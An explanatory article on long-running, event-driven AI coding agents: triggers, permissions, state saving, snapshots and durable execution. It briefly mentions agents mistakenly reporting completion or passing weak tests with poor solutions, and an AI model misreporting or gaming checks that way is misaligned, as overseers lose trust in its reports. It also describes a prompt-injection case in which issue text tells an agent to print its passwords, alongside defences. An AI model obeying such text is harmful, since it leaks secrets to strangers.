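# Asynchronous, event-driven AI agents that work over hours or days

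## What it means for an agent to work asynchronously

An asynchronous AI agent is a program built around a language model that keeps working on a task while the person who assigned it does something else. It is event-driven if it starts or resumes work in response to events such as a newly assigned bug report, a message, a failed test or a timer. In a chat window, by contrast, the model works only when replying to a message, so the work stops when the person leaves. An asynchronous agent may work for half an hour on Monday afternoon, stop because it needs an answer, and continue when the answer comes on Tuesday. How well it continues depends on the model, on what the surrounding software saved overnight, and on what other people changed in the meantime.

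### The agent and the program around it

For years, people used the word "agent" to mean different things. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, still lists the lack of an agreed definition among the obstacles to research. But Anthropic's working definition is also based on tools, and Willison's is good enough to build on.

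A tool here is any function the model can request, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. The model reads its input and writes a request for a tool. The program around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the input. The model then reads the longer input and writes its next request, and so on until it writes a final answer or a question instead.

That surrounding program is the harness. It calls the model, runs the tool calls and feeds back the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the harness and the model together. The harness matters more than usual when work lasts for days, because a language model can't wait on its own. The harness has to wait and then call the model again when something happens.

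The agent runs code and edits files in a sandbox, an isolated machine or container where mistakes do limited damage. The model can take into account only the text in its context window at one time, and a long task can fill that window. Many harnesses also keep a session log, an append-only record of every message, tool call and result. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the company's hosting service for agents, which keeps the log separate from the context window because a harness that shortens the text in the window can recover the removed messages only if it has stored them elsewhere.

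A trigger is the event that starts or wakes the agent. A turn is one stretch of agent work between two human inputs. A run is all the work on one task, from the first trigger to the final result, including any pauses.

### An invented run over two days

In this invented example, an online shop wants to let customers store a second delivery address. On Monday at 16:00, a developer assigns the issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests) to an agent. The agent reads the code, starts on the change, and after 25 minutes asks whether old orders should show the address from the day of the order or the customer's current one. The developer has gone home and answers on Tuesday at 09:40.

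The agent works for another 40 minutes and then asks the developer to approve a database migration, a change to the structure of the stored data that can be hard to undo. The developer approves it at 14:00. At 14:15 the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the shared code. A reviewer comments on Wednesday at 11:00, the agent pushes a fix at 11:20, and the reviewer merges the change at 11:30.

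| Trigger | Agent works | Turn ends with | Wait that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:00, issue assigned | 25 min | a question | 17 h 15 min |
| Tuesday 09:40, answer | 40 min | a request for approval | 3 h 40 min |
| Tuesday 14:00, approval | 15 min | a pull request | 20 h 45 min |
| Wednesday 11:00, review comment | 20 min | a fix | 10 min, until the merge |

The elapsed time, from start to finish, is 43.5 hours. The working time, when the agent is active, is 100 minutes, or about 4% of that. A model twice as fast would save 50 minutes, about 2% of the elapsed time, while an answer on Monday evening could save most of a night.

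The number of turns in the run depends on how a turn is defined. Anthropic's autonomy study measured a turn from when Claude starts working until it stops, whether because it has finished, has asked a question or has been interrupted by a user. By that definition, the example has four turns. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a request for approval instead pauses the turn, which continues once the reply arrives (Chen, 2026, *Unlocking the Codex harness*). Tuesday's work would then be a single turn from 09:40 to 14:15, lasting four hours and 35 minutes but including only 55 minutes of work. A report that an agent's turns last several hours may therefore mean that the agent was working for most of that time or that it was waiting for approval.

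Waits for machines also make the figures harder to interpret. The same 20-minute test run looks like working time if the agent stays running until it finishes, but like waiting time if the harness stops the agent and restarts it when the results arrive.

### Three meanings of "long-running"

Vendors and engineers call many different kinds of agents "long-running". *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of the term, and most confusion about the subject comes from conflating them.

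One is reasoning over many dependent steps, where the agent has to keep its plan coherent and recover from a mistake it made ten steps earlier. Osmani thinks this depends mostly on the model's quality. A good example is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not qualify, because a thousand people could solve them side by side. Both examples come from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's much-quoted "time horizon" measures how long a task takes a skilled human, not how long the agent runs.

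"Long-running" can also mean that a process stays active for hours. Osmani cites Anthropic's report of more than 30 hours of autonomous coding in internal tests, including one run that produced a chat application of 11,000 lines. Much depends on the harness in such runs, because it may call the model thousands of times and has to survive a crash many hours in. A monitoring service that checks the same dashboard all day is also long-running in this sense, even if it does no hard reasoning.

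Another kind of agent keeps the same identity for weeks and is mostly idle. The best description of this kind is *Long-running agents*, by the hosting company Cloudflare, in which an agent exists continuously but runs intermittently. It has a name, stored data and a set of events that can wake it, and it uses no computing power between events. Cloudflare gives typical waits of seconds to days for a user's input, hours to days for a human approval and up to months for a scheduled wake-up. In another of its examples, 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, so about 100 are awake at any moment. These figures are illustrations rather than measurements, and they come from a company that promotes its hosting by saying that idle agents cost nothing. The pattern is still plausible. Osmani adds that a persistent agent may also accumulate memories of its user from one task to the next, which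 Cloudflare's hosting model leaves open.

The invented run is long-running only in Cloudflare's sense. It involves modest reasoning and its longest active stretch is 40 minutes, but some part of the system has to persist from Monday to Wednesday to receive an answer, match it to the right question and continue. A vendor's claim that its product coded for 30 hours without a break is weak evidence that the product can do this, because an unbroken run doesn't test whether it can resume after stopping.

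### What a training episode leaves out

Developers train many agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. An episode is one attempt, from the reset of the environment to the final reward.

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, write out the usual loop. The environment is in some state. The model reads its context, reasons for as long as it likes and produces an action, and only then does the environment move to its next state. The loop repeats until the environment reaches a terminal state, such as a submitted answer. If *s*ₜ is the state at step *t* and *a*ₜ the agent's action, then

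*s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where *T* is the rule by which the environment changes. The length of time the model spent thinking appears nowhere in the formula. The model could take a second or an hour and find the same world.

This is a fair simplification for much coding work, as Schneider and colleagues acknowledge. Between 16:00 and 16:25 on Monday, the agent edits a private copy of the code that nobody else touches. Problems arise in the gaps between turns, and the usual episode doesn't test how the agent handles waiting, interruptions, lost context, or a world that has changed by the time it resumes.

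The agent in the invented run waits for almost 42 hours. In a typical test with a simulated customer, a second language model plays the customer and its reply is the next thing the agent reads, so replies are never late or missing. Training in this setup gives the agent no practice in deciding what to do while it waits, such as whether to stop, finish the part of the task that doesn't depend on the answer, or send a reminder.

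An interruption is different because it arrives while the agent is working. Suppose the developer had written at 16:10 on Monday that business customers should keep a single address. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* They stopped models partway through reasoning on maths and programming problems, inserted a correction that the right answer depended on, and let them continue. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. In roughly 80% of the errors after such updates, the models had failed to check and take in the new information. Adding a short instruction removed the loss on the easier maths problems but only reduced it on the harder maths and programming problems.

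That is a real weakness, though its size in practice is hard to guess. Wu and colleagues mainly tested fairly small open models on single questions, not agents with tools. They also interrupted the models mid-reasoning, while a harness can hold a message until the agent's next step.

The standard loop fits the job least well when the agent returns to a changed world. Overnight, a colleague may have merged a change to the same customer table, so the agent's half-finished work now relies on code that has changed. Schneider and colleagues call a small-scale version of this the stale-state problem. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on two arcade games, Frogger and Snake, which move on after a set number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) whether or not the model has chosen an action. A model trained on versions of the games that waited for it lost at least 97%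 of its reward at the fastest speed. In Snake at that speed, training on the live game instead, with no other change, raised the reward on the practised tasks from 0.02 to 0.55. The first model evidently lacked practice under a running clock. But these are gaps of a few hundred tokens in a game, and it is unknown how far the result carries over to a codebase left alone for 17 hours.

Two widely used agent tests also freeze the environment while the agent works. SWE-bench asks agents to fix real software issues, and τ-bench has them serve simulated customers. *ARE* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025) objects that this design excludes late messages and new events. Its own environment, a simulated smartphone, keeps a clock running during a turn. In one scenario, a user wants a password forwarded as soon as his mother sends it. The agent asks her for it in the chat app and is looking for her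 reply there when she emails it instead. A frozen environment could not have produced this event. But ARE's clock still stops between turns, while the simulation waits for the user's next message, and the nights in the invented run fall between turns.

Lost context is the least visible of the four. The model's context can hold everything that has happened since the reset in a short episode, but it may hold nothing after a long pause. Cloudflare describes an agent that starts a 20-minute test pipeline and goes to sleep. When the result wakes it, the original prompt, the pending tool call and the chain of reasoning are all gone from working memory. An agent that worked something out about the shop's old orders on Monday can use it on Tuesday only if the harness stored it and puts the right part back into the model's context.

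## Starting a run from an issue, a message or a schedule

The invented run began at 16:00 on Monday, when a developer assigned an issue to the agent. Before the agent could read any code, the harness had to check who had sent the event, decide whether it belonged to an existing run, prepare a sandbox and assemble the text for the model. Mistakes at this stage are serious because the person who could correct them has usually moved on to something else.

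### What can start a run

Often a person asks for the work directly. On GitHub, a site where many teams keep their code, a developer can assign an issue to GitHub's Copilot cloud agent (formerly Copilot coding agent) or mention the agent in a comment on a pull request. In Slack, a workplace chat app, mentioning Codex creates a task and the results come back as a reply, according to OpenAI's *Use Codex in Slack*.

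A person can also write the task once and attach it to a kind of event, which GitHub calls an automation. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* lists the triggers as a new issue, a new pull request, new commits (saved changes) on a pull request, and an hourly, daily or weekly schedule. *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026) adds comments that contain a chosen text. The code editor Cursor has a longer list in *Automations*, which includes finished test runs, new errors in a monitoring service, pager alerts and a particular emoji reaction in Slack.

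Other programs can start an agent too, by sending a web request to an address reserved for the task. In one of Anthropic's examples for its coding agent, Claude Code, a monitoring tool sends such a request when errors pass a threshold. The agent compares the errors with recent changes and opens a draft pull request for the on-call engineer to review.

Scheduled runs don't always start when expected. Anthropic warns that a run set for 9:00 can start several minutes late. A schedule written as a bare cron expression (a compact code for recurring times) uses UTC, so "9" means 11:00 in Berlin in summer. If the schedule is stored on the developer's own computer, the computer has to be awake. Carrow (2026), in *VS Code Agents Can Now Work While You're Away*, notes that the code editor VS Code may make up for several missed runs with a single one. A prompt that asks for yesterday's changes will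 then miss some, which can be avoided by asking for changes "since the last run" instead.

### Who may start the agent, and whose name it uses

The harness has to check that an event is genuine and that the person behind it is allowed to use the agent. A secret key is usually enough to verify that a web request is genuine. Anthropic gives each task its own key, which can only start that task.

GitHub lets only users with write access to a repository (a project's stored code and its history) start Copilot there. Its automations ignore events from everyone else unless the automation's creator chooses to allow them. Cursor does not run on pull requests from forks (outsiders' copies of a repository) until somebody has merged them, because the agent would be running a stranger's code with the project's permissions.

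The agent then needs an identity, because the changes it pushes and the messages it sends will carry somebody's name and use somebody's access. Anthropic's scheduled tasks act as the person who created them. Their commits carry that person's GitHub name, their Slack messages come from that person's account, and by default they can use every outside service the person has connected to Claude. A colleague who opens a pull request may therefore start an agent that can write to the creator's issue tracker. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. The remedy is to remove every connection the task doesn't need.

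Cursor offers a service account, an identity that belongs to the automation instead of a person. OpenHands' *How to Use Background Agents to Offload Coding Tasks Asynchronously* argues for this separation, citing guidance that agents should have their own identities and credentials that expire when the task ends. OpenHands sells software for managing agents, so it has a commercial interest in this recommendation, but I can't see a good case for running a team's shared automation on one employee's access.

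A service account has a drawback too, because it can remove a check on who approves an automation's work. GitHub attributes an automation's pull requests to its creator, who can't approve them, just as people can't approve their own work. Under Cursor's service account, the author is a user called "cursor", so that rule alone wouldn't stop the creator from approving the automation's pull requests. A team that wants someone else to review them has to require that separately.

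Credentials tied to a person's account can also expire. If the creator's GitHub connection lapses, Anthropic's scheduled tasks skip their runs for up to 72 hours and then turn off. The only sign may be that a morning report stops arriving.

### Joining a run or opening another

If the developer's 16:10 correction about business customers arrives as a comment on the issue, the system could add it to the current run, hold it until the agent stops, or use it to start a second run.

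GitHub says that Copilot receives an issue's title, description and existing comments when it is assigned, but never sees comments added to the issue later. The developer has to put any later correction in the pull request that Copilot opens. Mentioning Copilot in a comment there starts a new session, which has context from earlier sessions on the same pull request. GitHub advises reviewers to submit their comments as a batch to avoid a string of separate requests.

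Claude Code's GitHub triggers open a new session for every event, so two updates to one pull request produce two independent sessions. This works well for reviewing each version afresh but badly for a correction, because the new session starts with no record of the earlier one's work.

A team that builds its own harness can do better by storing the issue and pull request numbers with each run. A comment that changes the requirement should reach the agent at its next step, before it does more work based on the wrong assumption. A small addition can wait until the turn ends, and only separate work needs another run.

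### Preparing the sandbox and the text

The order of the next steps matters for security. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex creates a container and copies the chosen version of the code into it. A setup script, which has access to the internet and to secrets such as passwords, then installs what the project needs. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts and, by default, cuts off the agent's internet access. It keeps the prepared container for up to 12 hours, and an optional maintenance script can update a container built from older code.

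The harness also has to pick the right repository. *Codex in Slack and Linear* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex chooses the best match for a Slack message and falls back on the most recently used environment if the message is ambiguous. Someone who has just switched projects could therefore get a plausible change to the wrong codebase. Naming the repository in the message makes this less likely.

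The task text usually combines a request, standing instructions for the project and details of the event. Anthropic separates these by how far the agent should trust them. The saved prompt arrives as the agent's assignment but doesn't count as approval for later actions. Text sent with a web request, such as an alert, arrives in a block labelled as untrusted data, and Claude is told to ignore instructions inside it unless the saved prompt says otherwise. When setting up the task, it is easy to forget to mention the block in the saved prompt, in which case Claude will leave the alert unread.

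### Failures at the start

When two pull requests for one issue open moments apart, the same webhook has often arrived twice. A webhook is the web request a service sends to announce an event, and many services send it again if the receiver doesn't confirm it quickly. The receiver should store the delivery's identifier before it starts the agent and ignore any repeat. If it stores the identifier afterwards, both copies can start the agent. Some Cursor automations use a similar method, in which the caller adds an idempotency key and a retry with the same key and content reuses the first run.

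Checking identifiers catches only exact repeats. If a developer assigns an issue and labels it, and both actions are triggers, the harness receives two events with different identifiers. It therefore also needs a rule that each issue has at most one active run.

Events can also go missing. Anthropic drops GitHub events above an hourly cap. A nightly run that looks for issues with no agent assigned will catch the issues whose events were dropped, and Anthropic allows one task to have both a GitHub trigger and a schedule.

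An agent can also trigger itself. For example, if an automation starts on new commits and then pushes a commit, that commit starts another run. The signs are repeated runs at short intervals and a growing bill. The usual remedy is to ignore events from the agent's own account, but this fails if the agent uses a person's account, because the harness can't distinguish the agent's comments from that person's. The agent then needs a separate account, or a hidden marker in everything it posts.

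Two automations can trigger each other in the same way. GitHub warns that an issue opened by one automation may trigger another. By default, it requires a person's approval before a pull request from Copilot can start GitHub Actions workflows, the project's automated scripts. This requirement keeps the scripts from running unapproved, but it may not prevent one agent session from starting another. Capping the number of runs that can start each hour limits the damage, whatever the cause.

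When two runs edit the same branch (a separate line of changes), one run's push may be rejected, or its tests may fail in code it never touched. Claude Code creates its own branches by default. Copilot normally gets a new branch for each task and can push only to that one, but a comment on an existing pull request gives it access to that pull request's branch, where a person or an earlier session may still be working. The harness should allow one writer per branch and queue the rest. If runs on separate branches change the same lines, their changes will still conflict at the merge. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* advises against having two threads modify the same files.

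The most serious failure is prompt injection, in which a stranger puts hostile instructions in text the agent reads. An issue might describe a real bug and then ask the agent to print its passwords in a comment. VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* reports that researchers extracted secrets from three agents with such text. Signs of an attack include changes unrelated to the issue, requests to unfamiliar sites, and keys in a comment or commit.

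Checking the sender gives limited protection, because a maintainer with write access may assign an issue that a stranger wrote, and the event then passes the check. GitHub doesn't show the agent comments written by people without write access, but it describes no such exclusion for the issue's title and description. It also removes hidden text, such as HTML comments, but visible instructions still reach the agent. Anthropic labels untrusted data, but the label only helps if the model treats the data accordingly.

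Limits on what the agent can do are more dependable, because they hold even if the model is fooled. An agent that sorts new issues needs permission to change labels and little else. It can't leak a password that the harness removed before the run, and turning off its internet access leaves it fewer ways to send data out. Cursor's automations can also keep notes from one run to the next, and Cursor warns that untrusted input may result in misleading notes that affect later runs. This memory feature is on by default, so anyone whose automation reads strangers' text should consider turning it off.

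### What the task must say

The Codex manual recommends four parts for a prompt: the goal, the context, the constraints and what must be true when the work is done. An unattended run also needs limits and reasons to stop. For the online shop, the task might read:

> Let customers store a second delivery address. Change only the account and checkout code. Business customers keep one address. Old orders keep the address from the day of the order. Install the project with the setup script and run the full test suite before changing anything. The work is done when the suite passes, including new tests for adding, choosing and deleting the second address. If anything else is unclear, choose the option that is easiest to undo and list it in the pull request. Stop and report if the change needs a database migration, if one test still fails after three different fixes, or if a service is unavailable.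 Use at most 60 minutes and $20.

The sentence about old orders answers the question that stopped the invented run on Monday. If the task had included it, the agent would have reached the migration at about 17:05 that day instead of 10:20 on Tuesday. Nobody can foresee every question, so the task also includes instructions for handling the others.

Running the tests first shows which failures existed before the agent started. The completion test matters because a harness may report success without checking the quality of the work. In Anthropic's run history, "succeeded" means the session ended without a reported failure. Blocked network requests and unfinished work appear only in the transcript.

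The time and spending limits should also be set in the harness, since a model may not have access to its running time or cost. Other stopping conditions are harder to enforce from outside, so they have to be concrete. For example, "Stop after three failed fixes" is better than "Stop if you get stuck" because it doesn't leave the agent to decide what being stuck means.

### Loops that continue until a goal is met

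Some harnesses prompt the agent again each time it stops, until it reaches a stated goal. PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026) traces the idea to Geoffrey Huntley's "Ralph Wiggum method" of 2025, a short script that gave an agent the same goal over and over. OpenAI and Anthropic have since built versions into their products.

In Claude Code, the user sets a completion condition with a command. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that a small, fast model checks the condition each time the agent stops, and the agent starts another pass if the condition doesn't hold. The loop ends when the model finds the condition met or impossible, or when an error occurs that the user has to fix. Anthropic calls each pass a turn, although no person says anything in between.

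A simple loop of this kind handles questions badly. When the agent asked about old orders at 16:25, the loop would have immediately prompted it again, and the agent would have repeated the question or guessed. Codex has rules to prevent this. According to gu-log's *OpenAI's Codex Goals Guide* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's guide, Codex continues only if the thread is idle, no message from the user is waiting and the goal is within its budget. If a pass makes no tool calls, Codex doesn't start the next one automatically.

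The check is only as reliable as the evidence it uses. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes a version in which a second model judges from the agent's last response whether the goal has been met. If the agent mistakenly reports that it has finished, the judge could accept the claim. It is safer to name a command whose output shows whether the goal has been met, as OpenAI recommends for its own goals. Even then, an agent can pass weak tests with a poor solution.

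OpenAI says that Codex can pursue a goal for many hours and that users needn't monitor it. PHP Architect warns that long loops drift from their goal and that an overnight loop can be costly. Neither source provides measurements, but limiting the number of passes is a simple safeguard.

### Four products compared

The table's descriptions of the four products come from GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* and the OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor documentation discussed above, as of autumn 2026. Google's Jules and Cognition's Devin are other products of this kind.

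| Product | What starts a run | Where it runs | Limits | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Assigned issue, prompt, comment, schedule, issue or pull request event, outside tools such as Slack | Temporary environment on GitHub Actions | 59 minutes per session; one repository, one branch and one pull request per task | Branch or draft pull request, with a session log |
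| OpenAI Codex (cloud) | Prompt, or a mention in Slack or the issue tracker Linear | Container in Codex cloud | No internet for the agent by default; secrets only during setup | Answer and list of changes, which the user can turn into a pull request |
| Claude Code scheduled tasks (formerly Routines) | Schedule, web request, GitHub event | Anthropic's cloud or the customer's own environment | Schedules no more than hourly; hourly caps on starts | Session that the user can open, with changes on a branch; optional pull request or message |
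| Cursor cloud agents (Automations) | Schedule, web request, or event in a code host, Slack, Linear, Sentry or PagerDuty | Cloud sandbox or the customer's own machines | No pull requests from forks until merged; no repository by default for Slack and schedules | Pull request, review comment or Slack message |

These details change quickly. Anthropic launched Routines in April 2026, and aicentral's *Building Around the Builders* reported caps of five to 25 runs a day. By autumn the feature had a new name and hourly limits.

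Copilot's 59-minute limit is the firmest in the table, and GitHub says nobody can extend it. The invented run would fit within it, but a three-hour job would not. GitHub advises splitting such a job into smaller tasks, each of which can build only on what the earlier ones saved.

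## Saving the state of a run

When the shop's agent stopped at 16:25 on Monday to ask about old orders, its run included much more than half-edited code. The harness had a session log and was waiting for comments on the issue, and a timer may have been counting down to a reminder. The sandbox contained the edited files and perhaps a test server the agent had started. The agent also had credentials for the repository and a limited amount of time and money left. Its question was already on the issue page, where the developer could read it whatever happened to the sandbox.

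### What survives a normal pause

In a normal pause, the host frees the agent's computing power until something wakes the agent. Cloudflare does this after about two minutes of inactivity. Coder's *Task Lifecycle* describes a pause for agents that work in a container, in which the whole workspace stops after an idle timeout and starts again with a later command or click. Coder dropped this feature from new releases in September 2026 and supports it only in a 12-month extended release for paying customers, but other container-based agents lose much the same things when they pause.

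| Part of the run | After a normal pause | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Session log | Returns if the harness wrote it to lasting storage | Append each event as it happens |
| Workspace files | Return if they were on a persistent disk | Keep the project on that disk, or commit and push it |
| Running processes | Gone, unless the host saves memory too | Restart them from a script |
| Timers and subscriptions | Stored schedules and webhook addresses remain; in-memory timers and open connections don't | Store every timer in a database |
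| Credentials | Stored copies remain but may no longer work | Fetch new ones on resuming |
| Remaining budget | Depends on where the harness keeps the count | Keep the count outside anything it can restore |
| Effects on outside services | Remain | Record them in the log |

Losing the session log does the most damage, and it can happen during an orderly shutdown. Coder saves the chat history while the workspace is stopping. By default, Docker gives a container 10 seconds to stop and Kubernetes gives it 30, but Coder recommends five minutes to allow for slow disks and other shutdown scripts. If time runs out before the save finishes, the workspace still stops normally, but the history may be empty when it restarts. A harness that writes each event to outside storage immediately avoids this problem.

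An agent may no longer have earlier messages that still appear on the screen. Coder's interface and the agent keep separate records of the conversation, and some agents can't reload theirs, so an agent can start with no memory of a conversation that the interface still shows.

In Cloudflare's service, a timer set in ordinary program code is lost when the agent goes to sleep, along with open web requests and any code waiting for their answers. A schedule stored in the agent's database survives and wakes the agent. A one-minute test misses this problem because both kinds of timer work while the agent is awake, and it doesn't go to sleep during the test.

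Credentials and budgets need care because the saved copy may be out of date. Suppose an agent has spent $12 of its $20 limit and the harness restores a checkpoint from when it had spent $5. If the checkpoint includes the amount spent, the agent can spend another $15, for a total of $27. An old checkpoint can also restore a permission that someone has since revoked. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a research system that runs agents and addresses both problems. When the system starts a copy of a run from a checkpoint, it compares the saved permissions with the current ones, removes any that have expired or been revoked, and reserves the copy's budget from the parent run's budget.

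Restoring a sandbox does not undo changes the agent made outside it. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that updates a remote database and writes a local report about the changes. Restoring the sandbox brings back the old report, but the database keeps the new records.

### Snapshots

A snapshot is a copy of the sandbox at one moment. The simplest snapshots contain only the project's files. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents, Cline and Hermes, that keep such snapshots in a hidden Git repository, separate from the project's own history. Cline takes one after each file change or terminal command. If the user has turned the feature on, Hermes takes one before it writes a file or runs a command that it recognises as destructive. By default, Hermes keeps at most 20 snapshots per project and leaves out files larger than 10 MB, so a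 large test database would be missing from the restored copy.

Cline lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring only one can leave the two inconsistent. Suppose the shop's agent changes the checkout code and the tests pass. If the developer then restores the earlier files but keeps the conversation, the agent has a record of passing tests for code that no longer exists.

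A machine snapshot saves memory as well as files, so it includes the running processes. When the harness requests a snapshot from the sandbox service E2B, E2B briefly pauses the sandbox while it copies the files and memory. The original sandbox then continues. To resume from the snapshot later, the harness creates a new sandbox from it, with the same programs running and the same data loaded.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that the saved files and memory have to come from the same moment. If the harness restores only the files, a running program still has contents in memory that are no longer on the disk. If it restores only the program, the program continues with files that have changed since its memory was saved.

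Dong and colleagues also measured how long saving and restoring a sandbox took during a software-repair task. E2B, running on their own machines, took about 1.1 seconds to save and 0.4 seconds to restore. DeltaBox, which copies only what has changed, needed 11 milliseconds of work to save and about 2 milliseconds to restore. A method that copied only the files and rebuilt everything else by repeating the agent's earlier actions took 14.2 seconds to restore. These differences matter in training and in search, where a system may restore a sandbox after almost every step, but they hardly matter for a run that waits 17 hours. Memory size can matter more, since E2B reports that saving takes about four seconds per gibibyte of memory, or roughly a minute for a machine with 16 gibibytes.

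Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026) explains why the company chose machine snapshots for its coding agent Devin. When Devin has to wait for a test result or a review, the service saves the machine's memory, processes and files, then shuts it down. The session resumes from the same point when the event arrives. Cognition, which sells a snapshot-based service, argues that containers can't do this reliably. That seems too strong as a general claim, because Guo and colleagues list the container tool Podman among the systems that can save and restore both files and processes. Cognition also reports that snapshots took longer to build than any other part of its infrastructure, which is a good reason for most teams to rent this feature.

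Even a machine snapshot can't contain the other end of a network connection. By Tuesday morning, a database server will probably have closed its side, and programs in the sandbox will have to reconnect. Dong and colleagues had a related problem because the standard Python libraries for calling language models keep connections open for long periods. They moved those connections into a separate program so they could copy the agent's process safely.

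### Framework checkpoints

A framework checkpoint saves the harness's own data after each step, but not the sandbox. For example, in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, the developer describes the agent as a graph of nodes, each a piece of code that might call the model or run a tool. LangChain's *Checkpointers* explains that LangGraph runs the nodes that are due, then saves the accumulated data and the names of the next nodes before continuing.

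When a graph runs node A and then node B, LangGraph saves four checkpoints. It saves the first before it reads the input, the second after, the third when A finishes, and the fourth when B finishes. If the program crashes during B, the harness can load the third checkpoint, which records B as the next node, and rerun only B. If two nodes run in parallel and one fails, LangGraph keeps the result of the other.

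The size of the nodes therefore determines how much work the agent can lose in a crash. If a single node contains the shop agent's whole 25-minute turn, a crash in minute 24 means the agent has to start the turn again. The agent loses only one call if every model call and tool call is a separate node.

LangGraph also lets developers choose when it writes checkpoints. One setting writes only when the graph stops, so a crash before then loses everything since the start. Another writes in the background while the next step runs. Despite its name, the "sync" setting in the JavaScript edition waits for writes to finish only at the end of the run, so a crash can still lose recent checkpoints. If the crash comes before the first write has finished, the checkpoint store has no record that the run began. LangChain recommends that the harness record each accepted task in a separate place before starting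 the graph. The harness could do this when it stores the webhook's delivery identifier.

A saved step can still run again. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) found that LangGraph 1.2.9 reran recorded work after a forced kill.

Cloudflare leaves the choice of checkpoints to the developer. Its example stores the note "prepared" before an expensive job and "executed" after it. If the host stops the agent, the recovery code reads the latest note. It runs the job again if the note is "prepared" and only records the result if the note is "executed". This is easy to understand, but the developer has to decide how to recover each job.

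### Durable execution

Durable execution stores a record of a program's completed steps so that the program can continue from that record after a crash. Temporal, which makes durable execution software, divides a program into a workflow, which determines what to do next, and activities, which handle all interaction with the outside world. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* illustrates this with a pizza order. The workflow adds up the price, calls an activity to look up the distance to the customer, waits 30 minutes and calls another to send the bill. Temporal's server records each request and result in an event history.

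Suppose the worker, the process that runs the workflow, crashes after the 30 minutes are over but before it requests the bill. Recovery then works as follows:

1. After 10 seconds without an answer (the default), the server schedules the work again, and a worker picks it up.
2. The worker fetches the event history and runs the workflow from its first line, with the original input.
3. When the code asks for the distance, the worker finds that request in the history and supplies the stored result. The lookup doesn't run again, and neither does the 30-minute wait.
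4. The code reaches the request for the bill, which isn't in the history. From here on, the worker sends real requests again.

This works only if the workflow is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same requests in the same order. In an example from Temporal, a workflow draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is 50 or more. It draws 84 on the original run and starts the timer, but on the rerun it draws 14, skips the timer and requests the next activity. The history has a timer at that point, so the rerun can't continue. By default, Temporal keeps retrying, which gives a developer time to fix the code.

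A language model causes the same problem as the random number, because it may request a different tool when it reads the same text again. Temporal's *AI SDK by Vercel integration* therefore requires model calls to run as activities, so that a rerun uses the stored reply instead of calling the model again. Some developers have argued that agents are too unpredictable for Temporal, but Temporal (2025) replies that only the workflow has to be deterministic. This answer is convincing, because the shop agent's loop always takes the same path when it gets the same stored replies and results.

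The difficulty is that the ordinary code around the model can take a different path when it is rerun. A direct call to the system clock or a random identifier can cause this, and so can a new version of the harness that the team installs while the run waits for an answer. If the new version does two steps in a different order, the rerun may not match the history. Temporal has a versioning system for such changes, but the team has to remember to use it.

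A long run can also exceed the limits on its history. Temporal's *Workflow Execution limits* caps the history at 51,200 events or 50 MB. A completed activity adds three events, so an agent step with one model call and one tool call adds at least six, which allows about 8,500 steps. A run can reach the size limit much sooner. If each model call stores 200 kB of conversation, 250 calls fill the history. Temporal's *Events and Event History* sets no limit on how long a workflow can run and recommends closing a large one and continuing in a new one with an empty history.

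Cursor moved its cloud agents to Temporal after trying a simpler design, in which a server picked up an agent and ran its loop to the end. Ma, in *What we’ve learned building cloud agents*, explains that failed servers and outages at model providers made this design fragile, and that the early beta often achieved only about 90% reliability. He credits the move to Temporal with raising this above 99%. He doesn't define a failure, so the numbers are hard to compare with anyone else's, but a tenfold reduction in failures would be large under most definitions.

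Cursor's workflows at first lasted as long as the agent. Cursor later replaced them with shorter ones that end after a single task, which makes it easier to install new versions. It also keeps the agent's loop, the machine's state and the conversation separate. Temporal runs only the loop, and Cursor saves and restores the virtual machines by other means.

### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Anthropic made a similar separation in Managed Agents (April 2026), its hosting service. At first, each container held the session log, the harness and the sandbox together. The agent could therefore edit files directly, and Anthropic didn't have to design connections between services. But when a container failed, the session was lost. Stuck sessions were also hard to diagnose, because engineers could see only a stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a failed container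 all looked alike. To find out more, they had to open a shell inside the container, which often also held users' data.

The new design separates the log, the harness and the sandbox so that one can fail without causing the others to fail. They communicate through a small set of calls.

| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Appends an event to the session log |
| `getSession(id)` | Fetches the log |
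| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness for an existing session |
| `execute(name, input)` | Runs a tool, in a sandbox or elsewhere, and returns text |
| `provision({resources})` | Sets up a new sandbox from a standard recipe |

Suppose the shop agent's log has seven events. Event 1 is the task. Events 2 and 3 are a request to search the code and the search result, events 4 and 5 are a request to read a file and its contents, and events 6 and 7 are a request to edit that file and a confirmation. The harness crashes before it calls the model again.

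1. The service calls `wake` with the session's identifier, which starts a new harness.
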